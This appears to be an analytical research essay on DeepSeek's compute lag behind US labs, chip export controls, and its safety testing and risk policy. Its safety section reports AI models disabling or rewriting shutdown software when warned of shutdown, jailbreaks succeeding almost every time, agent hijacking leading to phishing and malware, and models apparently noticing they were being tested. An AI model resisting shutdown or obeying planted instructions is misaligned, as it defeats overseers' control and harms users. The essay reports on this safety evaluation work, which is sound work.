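*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second for the H100 and about 2,500 trillion for the B300, the processor in GB300 systems. If training reaches 40 per cent of those speeds, 50,000 B300s would finish the training run in about 53 days. DeepSeek's 20,000 H-series chips would need eleven months, with none left for customers or experiments. Liang's figure of 50,000 is therefore reasonable for a company that wants to finish in two months.

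His remark about money is harder to explain. The first funding round raised $7.4 billion, or $148,000 for each of 50,000 chips. That is more than three times the $44,000 that Blablová and Rahman give as the H100's original price. Data centres and networks add to the cost, and Liang may have been thinking of the premium that Chinese buyers pay for chips Nvidia is not allowed to sell them. He also said that even if DeepSeek could assemble such a cluster, it could not afford to use the resulting model.

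DeepSeek had ample computing power to train a model the size of V4-Pro. Training it on 30 trillion tokens, a number chosen only for illustration, would take 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 13 days on all 20,000 chips. Liang hoped to begin training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 at the earliest. With the same amount of text, that would take less than six weeks. So the final training run was not the main obstacle. Liang said DeepSeek could force through a much larger model, but could not do enough research beforehand to train it well.

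### From less compute to months behind

A company with less compute can still reach the leader's present level later, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. This is algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability and relating each model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

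*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because within each family the methods stayed the same and only the amount of compute changed. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

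e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

A simple calculation turns this into a lag. Suppose that the leader and the follower use the same methods, and that capability depends only on compute multiplied by the efficiency of those methods. Efficiency grows 6-fold a year, the leader's compute grows *g*-fold a year, and the follower always has 1/*r* of the leader's compute. The leader's total then grows 6*g*-fold a year, and the follower is behind by the time this growth takes to reach a factor of *r*:

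lag in years = ln *r* / ln(6*g*).

Liang said DeepSeek had a twentieth of the American compute, so *r* = 20. The lag is 20 months if the leader's compute stays constant (*g* = 1) and 11 months if it quadruples every year (*g* = 4).

The shorter answer fits the historical record better. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year. At their value of *k*, this means the product of compute and efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, each year, which makes *g* slightly more than 4.

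Liang's most specific estimate of the lag, 12 to 18 months, lies between the two answers. His target also makes sense on these assumptions, at least in its easier version of six months. A company can trail by six months with at most 2.4 times less compute than the leader if *g* = 1, or 4.9 times less if *g* = 4. Liang hoped to do this with "a fraction" of the American compute, and a fifth to two fifths would be enough, depending on *g*. A three-month lag would require much more, between 45 and 64 per cent.

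The eight-month lag that CAISI measured for V4-Pro is shorter than the formula predicts. At *g* = 4, a company eight months behind has about an eighth of the leader's effective compute. DeepSeek could have made up the difference between a twentieth and an eighth with methods 2.4 times as efficient as the leader's. Alternatively, the "twentieth" may be a fraction of a US company's entire computing power. The tests compare individual models, and the gap in training compute between two models can be smaller.

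*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some support for the second explanation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article and the debate around it, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Some of them advanced the frontier. If V4-Pro took 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations, as in the example above, those models used at most 11 times as many, which corresponds to a lag of up to nine months at *g* = 4. Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, since Nesov guessed that one needed 3 × 10²⁶.

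The 6-fold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results range from no yearly gain to a 50-fold gain, depending on which Llama family *k* comes from. The next table shows the lag in months for a company with a twentieth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Leader's compute constant | Doubles yearly | Quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33 | 20 | 14 |
| 6-fold | 20 | 14 | 11 |
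| 20-fold | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 50-fold | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Even at the fastest rate of progress in the table, the company is seven months behind. To narrow the gap to six months, it would need more compute or better methods than the leader's.

Some newer evidence favours the lower rows. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls far faster than 6-fold a year, though a participant in the discussion thought even 16- to 26-fold might be slightly high. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI figures on how badly its models predict text before the later stages of training. Since early 2026 that error has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. But 机器之心 notes that improvement in scores on combined capability tests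 has not sped up nearly as much, so the change does not translate directly into a new rate of algorithmic progress.

Faster progress shortens the lag without improving the follower's position relative to the leader. The follower has a twentieth of the leader's effective compute in every row of the table, and the lag shrinks only because the leader takes less time to get twenty times ahead.

### What the formula leaves out

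The assumption of shared methods is the most generous one. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capability in recent years. That would make no difference to the lag if everyone learned of each improvement at once, because the formula depends only on the product of the two growth rates. US companies keep many of their methods secret, however. If the follower learns each improvement *s* years late, the lag becomes

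(ln *r* + *s* ln 6) / ln(6*g*).

With a six-month delay, the 11 months grow to almost 15, and the 20 months to 26.

Even a published method may help a small developer less than a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts design saves almost nothing in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives measured figures for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Switching to it from an older design was equivalent to using 6 times more compute in runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times more in runs a hundred times larger. If a new method gives the leader a 4-fold gain and DeepSeek a 3-fold gain, a 20-fold gap grows to 27-fold, which adds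 about a month at *g* = 4. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains are equal at every scale because they lacked the data to test this assumption.

Developers also need compute to find new methods in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

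In that model, a company with as many researchers as the leader but a twentieth of the research compute improves its methods at 26 per cent of the leader's speed (20^−0.45). DeepSeek also had far fewer people. Without other companies' discoveries, it would therefore fall further behind every year.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total number of operations an innovation requires from the number of chips that must work at once. A small company can make up for some of its chip shortage by running long experiments slowly, but if it owns 20,000 chips, it cannot properly test a way of dividing work among 50,000. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though individual training runs are modest in size, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning (training by trial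 and reward) all use it.

Data may cause a separate delay. Although Liang attributed all the differences with the United States to compute, he later said that the bottleneck for expert-labelled data was time, and that neither money nor chips would remove it. Chinese developers had started this work only about half a year earlier, while the US companies had been doing it for longer. He expected the problem to be largely solved within a year. If he was right about the bottleneck, DeepSeek would have trailed somewhat in the spring of 2026 even with unlimited chips.

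### Why following costs less than leading

Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic, because a follower does not have to repeat all the leader's work. Suppose ten ideas look equally promising, each takes one unit of compute to test, and only one works. A leader who tests them in random order uses 5.5 units on average to find it. If the leader publishes the answer, the follower needs one unit to confirm it.

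Followers also benefit from learning that something is possible. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it did not publish how it had trained them and hid most of their reasoning from users. But everyone could see that longer reasoning produced better answers, so a rival could use scarce compute on the idea with less fear of wasting it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a training method that worked, which let other developers follow at lower cost.

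A follower can borrow more directly through distillation, by training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts. The follower then benefits from training that somebody else paid for. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the compute used to train such a model understates the total needed to produce it. Distillation is normal practice when the stronger model's owner permits it. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to improve small open models from Alibaba and Meta, and gave the improved models away.

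OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing so, and in February 2026 it complained to US lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the same practice that month. It attributed only about 1 per cent of the 16 million conversations it counted, or a little over 150,000, to DeepSeek.

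DeepSeek's researchers had replied to OpenAI's accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published their paper on R1. They denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model was trained on web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models. Their reply came before Anthropic's accusation and does not address it.

If Anthropic's count is right, distillation from Claude may have improved particular skills, since 150,000 well-chosen examples are almost a fifth of what DeepSeek used for its own small models. But these examples cannot explain V4 as a whole, because they are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a full training run. The count covers only the accounts Anthropic detected.

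Distillation shortens a lag but cannot remove it, because the follower has to wait for the leader to release a model, then collect its answers and train, test and release its own. The follower also cannot query a model that the leader has not released. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model.

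### Chip controls and Huawei's output

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that met the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, and later the H20. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of more powerful chips. In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20 too, which froze orders. In July Nvidia announced that it would receive the licences. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

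DeepSeek's chip supply depended on decisions in Washington as well as on price. Liang told one investor that Nvidia's B200 would be worth buying in any quantity, but he did not believe anyone could get it. He also said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". It is unclear from the transcript which chips he meant or whose rules they broke.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad. It is unclear how much computing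 power DeepSeek rented abroad. Liang said DeepSeek had built all its own clusters, so the rule may have affected it less than Moonshot.

Huawei could not fill the gap. Liang said that it took four Ascend 950s to match one Nvidia GB300, and that the Ascend 950 reached the market two years after comparable Nvidia chips. An outside comparison of the previous generation, by Blablová and Rahman, gave a similar result, with Nvidia's B200 running at three times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

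The quantities were also small. DeepSeek was getting 16,000 cards, while Liang estimated that China's large internet companies were getting well over 100,000. By raw speed, DeepSeek's cards were worth roughly 9,000 H100s, which would add almost half to its stock, but Liang said they could not train the next generation of models. ChinaTalk points out that Liang said DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to help build a domestic alternative to Nvidia.

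Huawei's output is low partly because US controls also cover the machines that make chips. The Chinese company SMIC makes Huawei's chips. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei's target for 2025 was 400,000 Ascend 910 chips for all its customers. Liang wanted 200,000 newer cards, half that number, for a single large model.

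Liang was more optimistic about software. Developers had long found Huawei's programming tools unreliable. He expected DeepSeek's TileLang, a programming language that works with different makers' chips, to help solve the problem within a year, with a 1 to 2 per cent loss of speed. He thought production would remain the bottleneck through 2028, though probably not in five years. Blablová and Rahman had forecast a substantial Chinese disadvantage until at least 2030. Liang also complained that China divided its limited chips among too many developers, while the United States concentrated on three.

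### Strategy or scarcity

DeepSeek seems to have chosen part of its lag. After R1 made it famous in January 2025, it could have raised billions of dollars, but it took no outside money for more than a year, while other Chinese companies ordered large numbers of Nvidia chips. Liang admitted that DeepSeek had little computing power in 2025 and began expanding it aggressively only in 2026. He also kept prices low, although higher prices could have paid for more chips.

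Moonshot's progress is another reason to doubt that scarce computing power explains all of DeepSeek's delay. Moonshot worked under the same US export controls with about as many employees, and by October 2026 its best model had overtaken DeepSeek's. DeepSeek spent much of that period improving its small model. The comparison is not decisive, because Moonshot may have had access to more chips, but export controls alone cannot explain why DeepSeek was behind another Chinese company.

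The argument that a chip shortage caused DeepSeek's delay rests largely on what Liang wanted to do with more chips. He said the company calculated the largest model its chips could support and built that one, rather than stopping at a size it considered large enough. DeepSeek would not need to explain its model sizes this way if it had chosen to lag. Liang also believed in scaling (improving models by enlarging them and their training) and said the company was still far from the point where scaling might stop working.

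Much of DeepSeek's restraint also made sense for a company short of chips. Pursuing fewer users left more computing power for research. Higher prices would have brought in more money, but money was of limited use if there were few chips to buy. Making models more efficient let DeepSeek get more from the same hardware, and Liang said explicitly that lower costs would let it use a larger model. The restraint could therefore reflect a philosophy, a sensible response to the chip shortage, or both, so it is poor evidence for either.

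DeepSeek's behavior when it could get more chips is better evidence. It was buying as many as it could at an acceptable price, even at some premium, and planned to train a model three times the size of V4-Pro. In 2025, by contrast, Microsoft held back chips it already owned. By May 2026 DeepSeek was trying to relieve its shortage, so the lag at that point was mostly forced.

The earlier decision not to raise money still set DeepSeek back, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much. Each doubling of a follower's share of compute shortens its lag by ln 2 / ln(6*g*) years, or between 2.6 and 4.6 months. If DeepSeek had raised money in early 2025 and doubled its share, it might have been three or four months closer to the frontier. It would still have had a tenth of the American compute, which implies a lag of about nine months at *g* = 4. To cut the lag to six months, it would have had to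 double its share again, when Liang doubted that he could find enough chips to spend the money he already had.

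## Safety testing and concern about AGI

According to McCarty's notes, the managers told the visitors that DeepSeek did no red teaming and that they worried mainly about job loss, not a hostile AI takeover. McCarty also wrote that China regulates uses of AI, not the models themselves. Most of this can be compared with published records to check how accurate the notes are.

### Whether DeepSeek did red teaming

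An undated DeepSeek document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, contradicts the managers. It lists "performing red team testing" among the company's safety measures, along with safety assessments and internal risk management. It also describes preparing special safety data for the later stages of training, which the head of data should have known about.

DeepSeek had also published test results before McCarty's visit. The September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 came with a safety evaluation that included red teaming with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. According to the news site Parameter, R1 and V3 scored slightly above the average of leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model gave more harmful answers under jailbreaks, and open models were the most vulnerable. DeepSeek's researchers called R1 "relatively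 unsafe" without additional risk controls.

DeepSeek may also have done safety testing that it did not publish. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly evaluated its models for "frontier" risks, the most serious dangers of advanced AI. The report did not include the scope or date of the evaluations. DIGITIMES also cited experts who said Chinese companies keep such work private because the authorities are watchful and bad news could hurt market confidence. This might explain why a manager would avoid the subject with a foreign visitor, though it explains a flat "no" less well.

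The claim was therefore wrong about the company as a whole, though McCarty may have reported it accurately. Someone who runs data centres may never see a safety test, and either manager could have taken "red teaming" to mean a permanent team of attackers or outside testers.

The "no" was also more accurate about results than DeepSeek's documents suggest. A month before the notes, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested V4-Pro for the US research group FAR.AI. V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But three simple kinds of jailbreak, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area.

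One of the three was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for V4-Pro's predecessor, V3.2. It worked on V4-Pro every time without changes. Red teamers normally begin with known attacks on the previous model, so either DeepSeek had not tried this one or it had released V4-Pro without fixing the problem. The researchers used DeepSeek's official service, so any filters there also failed to stop the attack.

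### What other testers found

NIST had already reported this weakness in September 2025. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, an updated R1, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

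CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, so it is worth looking for support from other sources. FAR.AI's later results on V4-Pro provide some. But the group's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably, also shows that safeguards vary greatly among US developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them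 below an estimated $14,000. Attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded, and the estimated cost of jailbreaking the four models varied more than a hundredfold. Weak safeguards are therefore not limited to Chinese companies or to companies that are behind.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail. But when warned that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, which suggests that it was trying to finish its task and had no fixed aim of staying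 switched on.

In November DeepSeek itself paid for an outside assessment of the August version of V4-Pro, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia, a Beijing safety consultancy, designed and ran the tests. DeepSeek agreed to a fee in advance and could not change the findings. The work included red teaming, so if the managers' "no" was true in June, it was no longer true by November.

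Concordia found V4-Pro much safer than the April version, but still vulnerable to jailbreaks. When attackers adapted their methods to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, the filters a company runs around a model on its own servers, raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points. They also reduced the share of relevant tests in which V4-Pro rewrote a shutdown script from 40 to 12 per cent.

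Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so the shutdown rates may not match behaviour in normal use. The effect of guardrails matters more for DeepSeek than for a closed developer, because people who download a model don't get the guardrails. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had also hired outside testers that month, so DeepSeek may have been following a wider change among Chinese developers.

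### Jobs and takeover

The managers' worry about jobs is the best supported of the four claims. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, said he was very positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. According to Reuters, he said AI could start to threaten jobs within five to ten years and take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. He wanted technology companies to act as "defenders" of the public when that happened.

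Chen described a future in which machines do the work and people need protection from the consequences. The forecast is drastic but does not require an AI that turns against anyone. The managers made the same distinction in their answer to McCarty, so he probably understood them correctly.

There is less evidence about what DeepSeek's staff thought about takeover. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors, and that he seemed to consider AGI worth pursuing for its own sake. A founder raising money has little reason to bring up catastrophe, but the investors, who asked about chips, data, organisation and profit, apparently did not ask about danger either. This is consistent with the managers' lack of worry but does not show that Liang shared it.

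By December the company's official position had changed. On the 3rd it published a policy on "systemic" risks, meaning those that could do large-scale harm. According to China's National Business Daily, the policy covers four: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai explains loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably steer, modify or switch off a model. DeepSeek also distinguished between a model that is able to deceive and one that is inclined to, a common distinction in research on AI takeover.

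The policy covers loss of control, which didn't trouble the managers, but its four risks don't include unemployment, their main worry. The policy sets rules for releasing models, and a company can't test a single model for its effect on employment. The policy doesn't prove that the managers had changed their minds, but somebody at DeepSeek thought loss of control was serious enough to plan for.

### An ordinary technology or the eve of AGI

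McCarty's remark that China seems to treat AI as "just another technology" does not fit DeepSeek. The remark was about the country, but it comes in an account of DeepSeek, so readers could easily apply it to the company. Liu reported that DeepSeek's June job notice said, "Humanity is on the eve of AGI." A recruiter has reason to make the work sound momentous, but Liang had said similar things to investors in May.

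In Momentum Works' translation, he said DeepSeek was now "quite certain" that it needed AI to help build AGI. AI could not yet do the research alone but was already very useful alongside people. Each model was supposed to speed up work on the next, which he called the fastest route to AGI.

This is why he wanted to solve continual learning before attempting general intelligence. A model that could learn on the job would make a much better research assistant, and the rest would be easy. Asked whether human knowledge set a limit, he pointed to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that in 2016 played a move no human Go expert expected. He also hoped that robots would one day build the next generation of robots.

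Liang did talk about the *business* of AI as an ordinary one. He expected reasonable profits rather than windfalls, and thought three or four Chinese companies would remain in real competition. He compared the shortage of AI specialists to past shortages of web engineers and pilots, which training soon relieved. A visitor who heard this could conclude that people at DeepSeek saw nothing special in AI.

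Liang's research plan is close to autonomous self-improvement, which DeepSeek's December policy later classified as a dangerous form of loss of control, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). His plan kept people involved, but he said AI was not working autonomously "yet". Concordia found that V4-Pro had only a limited ability to improve itself, so the conflict was not imminent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more worried, and on 30 November he proposed a speed limit on self-improving AI, according to Yicai.

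### What Chinese rules cover

McCarty's summary of Chinese regulation is about half right. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. In one sense they do regulate a use, because they apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China and exempt those that develop or use it without doing so.

Once a company opens a service to the public, however, its duties extend to the model itself. It must use lawful training data and respect intellectual property and personal information. If the service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report it. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities.

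For these assessments, a technical standard that Chinese regulators introduced in 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The questions are mainly about forbidden content, such as incitement against the state, and need not include jailbreaks, so a DeepSeek model could meet the standard and still be vulnerable to them.

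A summary reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC describes a paper on the filing system by researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba. By April 2025, about 2,353 companies had registered 3,739 tools. Rejected applicants often get little explanation. The researchers warned that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks, and wanted leading companies to adopt independent verification. DeepSeek staff had publicly argued for outside checks before two of its managers told McCarty that the company did no red teaming.

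The idea that China leaves models alone was more accurate in earlier years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US research institute, describes a period after the 2017 national AI plan when the government concentrated on developing the technology and the internet regulator had only a marginal role. The idea became less accurate after McCarty's visit. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would cover transferring a model abroad but exempt foreigners who use it through a website or app. An account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

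Those rules apply to models regardless of how they are used. According to a commentary in The Straits Times, Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so.

### What a six-month lag means for safety

When a company that trails the leader releases open weights, anyone can use abilities the leader's models already had, without the leader's safeguards. Suppose a closed US model becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw in January, and an open model can do the same in July. For those six months, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair the flaws, while attackers have to get past the US company's safeguards. From July, anyone can download a model with that ability. If the lag were three months instead of six, defenders would have half as much time for repairs.

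Struppek and colleagues argue that a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, a company can fix the model on its own servers but not the copies people have already downloaded, so a single jailbreak posted online will keep working on those copies indefinitely. On this view, a lag only postpones the harm, and the developer needs to finish testing before it publishes the weights.

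DeepSeek argued in its December policy that openness also helps defenders, because they can run a model on their own machines, researchers can inspect it, and the open-source community can build new safety tools. The benefit is real, but it depends on defenders acting faster than attackers. Concordia adds that a model with weaker dangerous abilities is not necessarily safer to release. It found V4-Pro behind both the best closed and the best open models in all five areas it tested, but still considered the open release a risk because the model resists jailbreaks poorly. A model's popularity increases exposure to such risks. V4.1-Flash, released in October, was the most-used model that week on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

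Under the policy, how much scrutiny a new model gets depends on how far DeepSeek lags behind its rivals. For each of the four risk areas, DeepSeek compares the model with what other developers have already released and places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the best open-weight model | standard safety assessment |
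| L2 | level with or above the best open-weight model, but below leading closed models | comparison with "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, committee approval |
| L3 | level with or above leading closed models | documented safety margin below the red lines, committee approval |

Every model DeepSeek plans to release openly must also be tested without guardrails. The red lines limit how dangerous a model may be. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from departments including management, safety and law, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek relies on the committee's judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses.

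The reasoning behind the tiers is that a weaker model gives criminals little if they can already download a stronger one. A model's tier can therefore fall as other models improve. Suppose a DeepSeek model's ability to assist cyberattacks stays fixed. It would be L3 in January if it matched the best closed model, L2 by April if closed models had moved ahead, and L1 by July if another open model had also passed it. It would then need only a standard assessment, although it would be no less dangerous than in January. On Concordia's results, the August V4-Pro would have been L1 throughout.

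A company that stays behind therefore faces the fewest obstacles to releasing its models, while one that catches up may have to keep its best model on its own servers. ChinaTalk thought Liang assumed in May that even AGI would be open, but under the December policy, closing the gap could prevent that.

A leader that takes time to be careful can also lose some of its lead to a close follower. Yicai reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. If a rival six months behind keeps working at the same pace during a two-month delay, it closes a third of the gap. A leader risks less by delaying if its rivals really are content to stay where they are.
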